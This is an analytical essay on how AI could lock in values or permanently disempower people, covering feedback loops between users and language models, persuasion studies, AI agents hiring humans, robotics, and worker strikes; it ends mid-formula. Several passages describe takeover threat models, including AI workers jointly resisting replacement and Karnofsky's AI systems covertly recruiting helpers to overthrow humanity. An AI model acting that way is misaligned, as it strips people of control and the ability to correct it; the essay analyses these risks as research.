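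The numbers are invented, and Hila presents a theory without data. The paper also describes two better outcomes. A lasting minority might keep checking because they care about accuracy or understanding, or institutions might require people to disclose their use of AI and show their sources. It calls such outcomes "metastable", meaning they last until conditions change enough to upset them. The model can therefore explain why a bad practice might persist for years after people recognised it as bad, but it gives no reason to expect the practice to last for millions of years.

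#### When reversal is no longer up to people

The analysts could all return to checking if they agreed to, but a whole society might not have this choice. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave the example of a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way of getting the work done, and the AI workers could together stop anyone who tried to replace them. Counting the AI workers, almost everyone doing anything in the world would eventually oppose going back.

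A group's loss of all power is a much better reason to expect permanence than the difficulty of switching. Switching can become easier, and people can relearn skills, but a group without any power can't regain it just by agreeing that it should. This kind of lock-in also requires far more capable AI than the analysts' example, because the AI workers must keep themselves running and resist interference.

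### From lost control to fixed values

People could lose control permanently while the world's values kept changing. The first part of Christiano's story ends roughly this way, with present human values only one influence among many, and not an especially strong one, by the time civilisation spreads through space. Nobody has chosen the values that prevail, and nothing in the story keeps them the same.

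Human powerlessness could still count as locked in under the broad definition used by Finnveden and colleagues. But it would be a value lock-in only if the powerful actors, which might be AI systems or automated companies, also settled into a narrow range of values. Excluding human values would rule out some possibilities, but the rest could still vary enormously.

#### When competition narrows values

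Competition could reduce the variety without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and others, who argue that competition between states makes whatever is effective mandatory, even if it is bad for people. Suppose that half of an economy belongs to companies that spend some of their profits on human welfare and grow by 4% a year, while the other half belongs to companies that reinvest everything and grow by 5%. The first group would own about 28% of the economy after 100 years and less than 1% after 500 years.

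For competition to narrow values in this way and keep them narrow, several things have to be true:

- holding a value must make its holders less competitive, and nobody must be protecting them from the consequences
- the same qualities must win everywhere, and must go on winning as technology changes
- powerful actors must copy their values accurately, and new actors with different values must rarely appear or succeed

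These conditions are most likely to occur together in a world where technology has stopped advancing and every region competes with every other. Karnofsky's galaxy of aggressive and hard-working beings might be an example.

#### When it does not

Competition acts on behaviour, and very different values can lead to the same behaviour. An owner who wants to fill the galaxy with art could reinvest all their profits for a thousand years before starting on the art. During that time, they would be just as competitive as an owner who wanted only growth. A fully automated company could also be as efficient as its rivals and still pay its profits to human shareholders.

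This is a serious difficulty for the claim that competition alone would push human interests aside. Loyalty would also have to be a competitive disadvantage, or owners would have to be unable to recognise it. Critch includes something like the second possibility, since the company directors in his scenario can't tell whether their automated businesses are serving people or just keeping them content. If alignment brought little competitive disadvantage and were easy to verify, competition would do much less to remove human values.

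The qualities that help a society survive may also change. A new weapon might favour large empires for a century, and a new means of defence might then favour small communities. Only a few kinds of society might survive at any one time, but which kinds survive would change, so no values would be locked in. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change and to produce more extreme ideologies. This is a reason to fear for human welfare, but also to doubt that any particular ideology would last.

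Weak competition can preserve variety too. If territory were easy to defend, a community could spend much of its wealth on art or religion without being conquered by one that spent everything on growth. A rich society might also have enough resources to let people pursue aims that brought no competitive advantage.

An institution that plans a lock-in uses resets, tests and supervision to prevent drift. Without such a plan, individual companies might still protect their own goals this way, but nobody would be protecting the values of society as a whole. Critch imagines companies whose real goals arose by accident from training in the early years of automation. Those goals might last if the companies copied them accurately and no newcomer could ever compete. Critch doesn't claim that they would last, and in his story rival companies keep improving their software, which gives the goals many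 chances to change.

The unplanned route therefore seems more likely to end in a permanent loss of human control than in permanently fixed values. But that loss could make a planned lock-in easier. If one automated company or state later defeated all its rivals, it could fix its own values, and people would no longer have the power to prevent it.

### Whether people would let it happen

In August 2026, Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected that these gradual scenarios leave out most of what people would do in response. Focusing on the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, he argues that both describe feedback that makes the danger worse but neither allows for feedback that would slow it down. In both accounts, he says, society therefore moves towards disaster with little resistance.

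Jedlička starts from the idea that people respond to what they think is happening. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or freedom may act before it does, so a widely believed warning could prevent what it predicted. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of advanced AI disrupts society enough to redirect AI development.

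Jedlička supports this with examples of resistance to technology. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI, activists have held hunger strikes, and others have tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. He thinks resistance to AI could grow stronger than in these examples, partly because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better at organising. He also thinks people who depend on the AI industry could form a movement to defend it. Some people might grow attached to AI companions and support their wider use, while others might resent AI as a threat to their independence.

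Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can control both the use of AI and public discussion of it. Early decisions can also have lasting effects, as they did when Britain's parliament settled a dispute over railway track width in 1846. He therefore expects many paths instead of one "global and permanent" disempowerment.

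#### Possible replies

Kulveit and colleagues wrote before this critique, but their paper contains several possible replies. They do describe feedback that protects people, since institutions need human workers, taxpayers and believers, and their central claim is that AI would weaken this need. They also expect some people to resist, but argue that automated surveillance and security forces could stop protests before they put real pressure on the government. Jedlička mentions this argument but considers it too small a part of their account.

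They could answer the point about different countries by appealing to competition. A country that restricted AI might preserve its citizens' influence but lose economic and military power. The most powerful countries would then be those whose citizens had the least influence. Christiano and Critch make similar predictions. This reply works only if restrictions would greatly reduce a country's power and countries couldn't agree to share that loss. If a few leading powers adopted similar limits, none of them would fall behind the others.

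Kulveit and colleagues also say that people can still intervene, and they propose measures such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions. They warn about what could happen if such efforts fail, so they would count a public backlash that led to good regulation as a success. It wouldn't show that their analysis of the incentives was wrong.

The historical examples show that people often resist new technology, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Timing is probably crucial, because a strike threatens an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance therefore has its best chance while AI does only part of the work. If wages rise during that period, as in the simplified model, many workers may be too comfortable to resist. His point about expectations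 matters here, because people who foresaw the later collapse in wages could organise before it arrived.

Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenarios might unfold for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. He also warns that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order and permanently set a society's path. A government that had defeated one revolt would have a strong reason to use AI to prevent another. Lock-in would then be deliberate, even if nobody had intended the changes that provoked the revolt.

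## Feedback loops between people and language models

A society's values might stop changing if people took many of their opinions from language models and companies trained those models on what people wrote. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence would barely affect. Nobody would have to plan it, and it wouldn't require AGI. Losing control to AI, on the other hand, wouldn't by itself stop a society's values from changing.

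They use "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and stays dominant, while the alternatives dwindle or disappear. In their mathematical model the dominant belief never changes again, but they don't require real cases to last any minimum time, so a lock-in could be much shorter than the millions of years Finnveden and colleagues have in mind.

### How an echo becomes evidence

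Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she suspects a local bridge is unsafe. The chatbot's developer trains the next version on conversations like hers, which makes that version slightly more likely to call the bridge unsafe. When she asks again, she takes the answer as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects her own opinion. She then writes about the bridge with more confidence, and the developer trains the following version on that too. Other users get the same answer and repeat it, even though nobody has inspected the bridge.

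Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested one round of this kind of loop in the laboratory. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time. Because the answers were noisy, the classifier could predict them better by favouring the more common one.

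New participants then judged more faces, seeing the classifier's answer after giving each of their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 51% of the time at the start and 61% by the end. People who saw other people's answers instead didn't become more biased, and people who worked with an accurate AI system improved. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can amplify a small error and pass it back to people. But it tested only one pass through the loop, and judging faces after a half-second glance is very different from forming a political or moral belief.

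### The theorem

Qiu and colleagues modeled mathematically what would happen after many circuits of the feedback loop. A group of agents, which can be people or AI systems, tries to estimate an unknown number μ, such as the weight a bridge can bear. In every round, each agent makes a new measurement with some random error. It averages its own measurements to form a private belief, then combines this with other agents' beliefs, giving more weight to agents that are more confident.

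Confidence here has an exact meaning. It is one divided by the variance of the estimate, so twice as many measurements give twice the confidence. It changes from one round to the next as follows:

q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

The terms have these meanings:

- p(t) lists the confidence that each agent has after t rounds from its own measurements alone
- q(t) lists each agent's total confidence, including what it has taken from others
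- W is the trust matrix, a table of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j is the weight that agent i gives to agent j

A weight of 0 means that an agent ignores the other, and a weight of 1 means that it considers the other's belief as reliable as its own. The mistake is in the last part of the formula, where agent i counts all of the other agents' total confidence as new, even though it already includes what they learned from agent i.

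What happens next depends on the spectral radius of W, written ρ(W). If someone multiplies a list of numbers by W again and again, the list will eventually grow or shrink by some average factor per step. The spectral radius is the largest such factor (formally, the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues). The theorem covers two cases:

- If ρ(W) < 1, every agent's belief converges to μ with probability 1.
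- If ρ(W) > 1, at least one agent's belief has probability 0 of converging to μ. If W is also invertible, meaning that its effect on a list of numbers can always be undone, this is true of every agent.

As printed, the theorem is about each agent's private estimate, which is just the average of the agent's own measurements and approaches the truth whatever anyone else believes. The proof is about the combined belief, so the theorem makes sense only as a claim about that belief.

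#### One model and 100 people

Qiu and colleagues apply the theorem to a group of people who talk to one language model and never to each other. The model gives each person a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the model a weight of λ₂. If there are N agents, including the model, then

ρ(W) = √((N − 1)λ₁λ₂)

The group therefore fails to find the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1. With 100 people and one model, N is 101, so the condition is 100λ₁λ₂ > 1. If the two weights are equal, each only has to exceed 0.1. This agrees with the figure in the paper, but only the product of the weights matters, so one could be below 0.1 if the other were high enough.

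To see why so little trust is enough, suppose that both weights are 0.11. For each unit of the model's confidence, each person takes 0.11 units. The model then takes 0.11 of that from each of 100 people, which gives 100 × 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.21 units. Confidence therefore grows by 21% each time round the loop, and after 50 rounds one unit becomes about 13,800. With weights of 0.09, one unit returns as 0.81 units and keeps shrinking. People's own measurements add confidence only in proportion to time, so they can't keep up with exponential growth from the loop.

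Qiu and colleagues checked this with 15 simulations at each of three levels of trust. When (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ was 0.9, the group approached the truth. At 1.0, it still approached the truth but became overconfident. At 1.1, it settled on a wrong number every time.

The threshold is so low because the language model adds up the confidence of 100 people as if they had formed their beliefs independently. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. If the language model likewise gave each of its 100 users a weight of 0.01, the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the language model more than themselves.

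#### How wrong the group would be

The theorem shows that the group won't settle on exactly the right number, but it doesn't show that the group will be far off. With weights of 0.11, the update rule makes the measurements from each circuit end up counting about 83% as much as those from the previous circuit. The final belief is therefore an average of many measurements, mostly early ones. If each measurement were typically off by 10 tonnes, and the errors were independent, 100 people would settle on a weight typically off by only about 0.2 tonnes.

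The loop is more dangerous when people share an early error. Suppose everyone's first instruments read too high, and better ones arrive later. The new measurements would gradually correct the old ones if there were no loop, but with the loop, the first ten rounds determine about 85% of the final belief, however many good measurements follow. Longtermists fear that lock-in would preserve moral errors in a similar way.

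### Simulated debates

The theorem is about numbers, so Qiu and colleagues also simulated a loop with opinions expressed in words. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics were four contentious claims from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One claim was that population decline is a great thing for future generations. In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and stated its own, and then the simulated people updated theirs. A larger model rated every opinion on a scale from 0 at one extreme to 1 at the other.

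Opinions converged on all four topics, ending near either 0.1 or 0.9. The group began in two camps on whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring earlier, with an average of about 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly everyone was close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that the pattern held across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

The instructions made this result likely. They required the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs, and described it to the simulated people as an expert. They also required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and ruled out answering that the issue was complex, which pushed opinions away from the middle. The simulation introduced no new evidence. It therefore illustrates how a loop could remove variety in beliefs, but is weak evidence that real people would behave this way. Qiu and colleagues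 say that future simulations should include new evidence, because a belief is locked in only if people find it hard to take such evidence into account.

### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They discarded messages that seemed to come from automated programs, extracted more than five million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

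The main measure of diversity takes two random concepts from what users wrote and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If this branch is usually large, the concepts are far apart and diversity is high. The scale runs from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when none are related.

If people were narrowing their ideas, diversity should have fallen over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5, and both changes were statistically significant. The second test was whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model, which had presumably learned from more recent human data. The trend turned downwards at all three switches the researchers could examine.

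They then followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for language, time and other differences between them. Diversity fell after updates on all six versions of the measure, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline on the main version narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). On the two significant versions, each update lowered diversity by about 0.11 standard deviations of the variation the other factors left unexplained, a small effect.

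Several things other than a feedback loop could explain these declines. A new version may be better at some tasks, so people use it for those and write about fewer subjects. Something else may have changed at about the same time, which is a known weakness of this method. Even if the new versions did narrow what people wrote, this wouldn't show that learning from users was the cause. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the declines occurred, and call for randomised experiments.

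The measure also records what people discuss, not which side they take. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty might mention the same concepts. Users could therefore come to agree completely without lowering measured diversity, or lower it by discussing fewer subjects while keeping all their disagreements.

### Whether models make people more alike

There is stronger evidence that language models make people's writing more alike. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily. The heavy users' essays resembled each other closely, and were 69% more likely to take no side than those of people without access. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote much like those without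 access. But participants chose how much to rely on the model, and the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

In a second test, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students' own revisions shifted the meaning slightly and in various directions. Revisions by three companies' models shifted it further and in much the same direction, even when the models were told only to correct the grammar. This test doesn't depend on who chooses to use AI, but the models did all the revising, and a student might have rejected some of the changes.

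Writing can become more uniform without opinions becoming more uniform. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues, who analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models made style more uniform but left the core content unchanged. In other work, ideas also converged. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an extreme case in which only 6% of the toy designs from ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those from people alone.

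The way people use a model seems to affect whether their ideas converge. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) found no convergence when the AI suggestions came from a deliberately varied set of characters, though the study was small. In experiments that *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites, groups of only AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while groups that included people kept more of it.

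The best direct test found no narrowing of opinion. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked to one of six language models, either about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. After discussing a policy, participants changed their ratings by an average of about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points, which was not clearly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). Each participant had a single conversation of about ten minutes, and nobody retrained the models afterwards, so the study tested how models influence people but not the whole feedback loop.

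#### One loop or many

Hewitt and colleagues found that the six models had very similar effects on opinion. Several competing companies may therefore provide less variety than they seem to, especially if they train their models on much the same text.

Companies could also adapt a model to each user. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people were most satisfied with a chatbot that represented their own political side and agreed with them, so companies have a commercial reason to build such chatbots. Qiu and colleagues object that this would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But in their mathematical model, a small echo chamber is less likely to lock in a belief. With one person and one language model, the condition for lock-in becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one of them has to give the other a weight greater than 1. If a million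 people separately became fixed in their opinions, they would probably disagree with each other, so society would be rigid but its values wouldn't have narrowed much.

### Whether the beliefs would stay fixed

Even in the mathematical model, lock-in lasts only while trust stays high enough. Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to trust that varies over time, but only if it varies slowly and always stays above the threshold. If the weights in the earlier example fell from 0.11 to 0.09 after 50 circuits, the confidence that the echo had built up would shrink to its original level after about 45 more, and people's own measurements would start to matter again. A scandal at an AI company or a generation that distrusted its parents' chatbots could lower trust in this way. A lock-in could last for millions of years only if something kept trust high for all that time.

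AI companies can also change how the loop works. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each receive one piece of evidence at the start, then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and of an AI system that learns from everyone. It compares the group's final belief with the average of the original evidence. Some ways of weighting the system's training data reliably brought the group closer to that average across different kinds of society, but only if the system updated slowly enough. Separate systems for particular communities or topics always helped, and replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one topic.

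People in this model always end up agreeing, with or without AI, so it can't show that AI causes agreement. They also never receive new evidence, which makes the model less useful than Qiu and colleagues' for judging whether a mistaken society could recover. But this model suggests that the harm depends on training choices that companies or governments could reverse.

People also learn from the world outside the loop. If a bridge that everyone believed was safe collapsed, they would give the collapse far more weight than one measurement among thousands. Language models, too, can learn from sources other than human opinion, such as mathematical problems with answers that a program can check. Qiu and colleagues accept that such influences work against lock-in but leave open whether they would prevent it.

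Moral beliefs have less of this protection, because no event refutes a value as plainly as a bridge's collapse refutes the claim that it was safe. But the theorem applies less clearly to moral beliefs, because it assumes that everyone is measuring the same number. People with different experiences may come to hold different values without making any error.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a direct effect on preferences called "reward lock-in". Suppose developers train a therapy chatbot to satisfy the preferences a patient has at the start. If at that point he approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may encourage them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them. This could keep one person's values from developing, but developers could end it by training the system on the patient's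 current preferences.

Value lock-in also depends on the values of powerful actors, including whoever trains the models. Even if all of a company's users came to share a belief, the company could still train its next model to question it. The loop would constrain the company only if the people running it shared the belief too, which is possible, since they probably use the same models. A government could also exploit the loop by training the country's only permitted chatbot on its doctrine. Like censorship, this might produce future leaders who believed the doctrine, but the lock-in would be deliberate, and later officials could still retrain the chatbot.

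The models in WildChat fell well short of AGI, so whatever effect they had didn't depend on it. But they were general-purpose models, so the results are weak evidence about narrow AI. Glickman and Sharot's classifier could spread only a bias about faces. Recommendation algorithms cover more subjects, and researchers have long suspected that they create echo chambers, though systematic reviews have reached no firm conclusion. These algorithms mostly select from content that people have already made. A chatbot can discuss religion, politics and family life with the same person in one evening, in words that the person may later repeat as their own.

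## AI that cannot handle physical objects

A language model that shapes what millions of people believe still runs on computers that other people build, power and repair. If those people stopped working, the model would soon stop too. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe avoids this problem because its AI also does physical work, although they don't claim that robots are necessary. An institution whose AI couldn't handle physical objects would need another way to get that work done.

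Some writers would still call such a system AGI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines AGI as a system that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could meet this standard and run a ministry even if it could not handle physical objects.

### The physical work a lasting order needs

For a locked-in order to outlast its machines, someone has to replace them. Computers can already do part of each essential job, but people have to do the rest.

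| Job | What computers can do | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Balance supply and demand, open and close switches | Replace transformers, dig up cables, clear fallen trees |
| Computer chips | Design the chips, control most steps inside the factory | Build the factory, service its machines, mine the raw materials |
| Repairs | Detect a fault, order the part | Reach the fault, fit the part |
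| Food | Steer tractors, plan deliveries | Mend the tractors, look after animals, pick delicate crops |
| Policing | Watch cameras, read messages | Search houses, arrest and guard people |

Machines don't need farms, but an institution that relies on human workers has to feed and house them, treat their illnesses, and let them raise the children who will take over their jobs. Even if it needs people only for repairs, it has to sustain a whole human society, whose members can change their minds. Robots would let the institution do without their cooperation.

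### Getting physical work done without robots

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI could be extremely powerful without bodies. He considers a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He roughly estimates that training the first such system would take 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each.

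Karnofsky compares copies of AI systems to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who can affect Earth only through the internet. They could earn money, recruit helpers and operate machines remotely. Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems are trying to overthrow humanity, so they would have to hide much of this activity. An institution that used AI to preserve its values could use the same methods openly.

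#### Paying people

AI agents can already hire people through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. According to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, one agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed the 303 jobs publicly listed on 20 February on a site where AI agents can hire people. Software posted 99 of them, though people may have been directing some of that software. The median pay was $25 per worker. Workers could hardly tell whether a person or software was hiring them, because the site labelled the employer as human for 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 that software posted.

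It is less clear how much work anyone did. The site listed only 37 of these jobs as completed, and it recorded no worker for 35 of those. By the end of May there were more listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 779 jobs, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that 48.5% required action in the physical world. But employers had cancelled 404 of them. Only 72 of the 779 had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and these came from 20 account names. Two rival websites had almost no jobs.

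The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a *WIRED* reporter who offered his services to AI agents on RentAHuman for $5 an hour and had earned nothing after two days. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to an AI company, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Every job he tried was advertising for AI startups. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, cautions that researchers need to repeat the early measurements on other sites and at other times before generalising from them.

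RentAHuman shows that software can hire a stranger for an errand, but a power station needs trained staff who turn up every day for years. An AI system would probably find them more easily by paying an ordinary company. Workers would also accept money only while it could buy things, so the institution would have to keep an economy running.

#### Persuading people

People will sometimes do things for an AI system because it has convinced them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about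 something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

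The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI's messages as short and as slow as the debaters'. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without this restriction and about 12 with it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

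Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy discussions, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Giving up a few pence is very different from spending thirty years repairing power lines for a regime. The participants were also talking to a stranger, and workmates who know and trust each other might be harder to persuade. But an employer can talk to its workers every day, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

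#### Giving orders

Most physical work already follows someone else's plan. A delivery driver takes the route software chooses, and a technician works through a list of faults from the control room. If a ministry or company handed its planning to AI, its workers might keep following instructions much as before. The AI wouldn't have to hire or persuade them, because they would be obeying their employer.

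AI could also change what workers can do, for example by watching through a camera on an apprentice's helmet and explaining which bolt to loosen next. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect a stage in which AI directs human labour like this before robot factories take over. One reader passed on David Manheim's objection that their estimate of what AI direction could achieve assumes worker quality follows a bell curve. If the best workers are many times better than average, he argued, the true figure could be much higher. Either way, good instructions make experienced workers easier to replace, which weakens their bargaining position.

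#### Running machines that computers already control

Computers already control valves, railway signals and electrical switches, and AI could operate these without human help. It could also run much of a modern factory. Most of the five million robots in factories worldwide (Euronews, *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested*, 2026) do one job in a place that engineers have built around them, so a welding arm can join car doors all day but can't move to repair the arm beside it.

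An institution that controls AI of this kind has more power to punish people than to maintain infrastructure. It could cut off a rebellious city's electricity within seconds, but it would need human workers to replace a burnt-out transformer. The threat of punishment may be enough to frighten people into doing this work for a while.

### The state of general-purpose robots

A general-purpose robot could do the remaining physical work, and many companies are trying to build one, usually in roughly human form. Humanoid robot shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Yu (2026), *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*.

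Few humanoid robots do ordinary work yet. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, notes that most are still in laboratories and showrooms. Yuzhakov, the founder of a Russian robot maker, cites Counterpoint Research figures in *Почему человекоподобные роботы плохо продаются* ("Why humanoid robots sell badly") showing that over 60% of the machines go to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and 5% to warehouses.

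Robots already at work are slow and specialised. In a Chinese car-parts workshop described in City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, humanoid robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. They now succeed more than 98% of the time, but at a 2% failure rate, a robot loading about 95 parts an hour would still need help nearly twice an hour. By the same article's estimate, humanoids will need at least eight more years to master skilled work in car factories, such as welding and wiring.

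At a BMW plant in the United States, a humanoid robot's only task for eleven months was loading metal parts. It loaded 90,000 of them, or about one every 50 seconds. Repair crews constantly face changes in parts and their positions, and Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* ("Humanoids in car factories are still losing to people") reports that humanoids slow down or stop when a part or its position changes.

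Robotics has progressed quickly. A robot equivalent to one that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs around $50,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The best robot hands are at least as dexterous as human hands, and Astra, a language model that OpenAI didn't design for physical work, can teach itself to paint with a robotic arm. Reliability is the larger obstacle, because it is much easier to build a robot that does a task once than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years, especially outdoors or in a dusty factory.

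Robots may take over some essential work long before the rest. A robot in Shanghai already installs memory cards in servers on a production line. An institution could therefore stop needing people to look after computers indoors while it still needs them to mend power lines in storms.

### If the workers refuse

Until robots can do the essential work, the people who do it have a power that they wouldn't have under AGI. If they stay at home, the computers that interpret and enforce the regime's values will eventually fail, even if the workers have no weapons, majority in parliament or access to the AI. The AI may be better than they are at every kind of thinking, but it still needs someone to do physical tasks such as replacing an electrical transformer.

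A regime whose AI can't handle physical objects lasts only as long as enough people consent to it or fear it. Threats can't fully remove its dependence on human workers, because somebody has to carry out the threats. If the regime uses human guards to force crews to work, it depends on the guards, and if it uses armed drones, it depends on the people who repair them. Frightened workers can also do a job badly on purpose, and an AI system that can't inspect a joint by hand may not find out until the joint breaks.

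#### Why refusal might fail

Workers would find it hard to coordinate a strike. A single electrician who stays home loses his wages and perhaps his freedom, and the power stays on. He would want to know that thousands of others would join him, but he can't safely ask them if AI reads their messages. Each worker might wait for the others even if all of them hated the regime.

The regime could also divide the work so that nobody doing it understood what it was for. One person might deliver a box, another bolt it to a wall and a third connect a cable, without any of them knowing they had installed a surveillance system. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see only the description of their task, not the employer's goal. For similar reasons, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that filters for harmful jobs would have to consider combinations of steps that look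 harmless on their own.

Hiding the purpose of a job from the workers who do it is useful for a secret project, but much less useful for a regime that everyone lives under. Electricians would know who governed them and could guess that the grid kept the government running. Secrecy also does nothing to prevent a strike by workers who object to the regime as a whole.

Past tyrannies also depended on human labor. According to Caplan, new leaders ended totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China, and popular revolt played almost no part. If manual workers put up with Stalin, they might put up with a regime that used AI to pay, watch and persuade them.

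Poland is a partial exception. In August 1980, a strike at the Gdańsk shipyard spread across the country, and the communist government agreed to allow an independent trade union, Solidarity. Sixteen months later, the government imposed martial law and arrested the union's leaders. It negotiated with Solidarity again after further strikes in 1988, and lost power the following year. By then the Soviet Union was no longer willing to rescue it, so the strikes alone may not have been enough. Still, the workers had kept Solidarity going underground for years, and the government had not found a way to run the country without them.

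#### Whether these replies hold for many generations

The regimes in these examples lasted for decades. At 30 years per generation, a regime that lasted a million years would need more than 33,000 generations of workers. It would have to train each generation and prevent each from refusing successfully. Even if a refusal succeeded only once in a thousand generations, about 33 would succeed over that time.

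AI planners might also make the workers more important than they were in the past. If AI systems that never aged did the leaders' work, a change of leader might no longer threaten the regime, but the workers would still grow old and need successors. Workers' past obedience to human leaders is weak evidence of how they would behave over periods hundreds of times longer than any regime has lasted.

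The regime could try to make workers share its values by having AI tutors teach its doctrine from early childhood. Workers who believed the doctrine would not want to overthrow the regime. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the persuasion would have to continue throughout people's lives, which an institution with cheap AI could afford. But children also learn from their parents and friends, and from hardship that contradicts what the tutors teach. The doctrine would have to survive these influences in every generation, at least among enough workers to keep the essential machines running.

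A strike could succeed without ending a lock-in. Crews might demand shorter hours or better housing, and a regime could grant both without changing its doctrine. To change the regime's values, the workers would have to want different ones, hold out until the regime agreed to adopt them, and make sure it kept its promise after they restored the power.

### A power grid with human crews

Suppose AI plans a national grid of 10,000 power lines while 5,000 people repair it. The number of weeks before the grid collapses during a strike is

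T = L / (F − Cw)

The terms have these meanings:

- L is the number of broken lines at which the grid collapses, here 500
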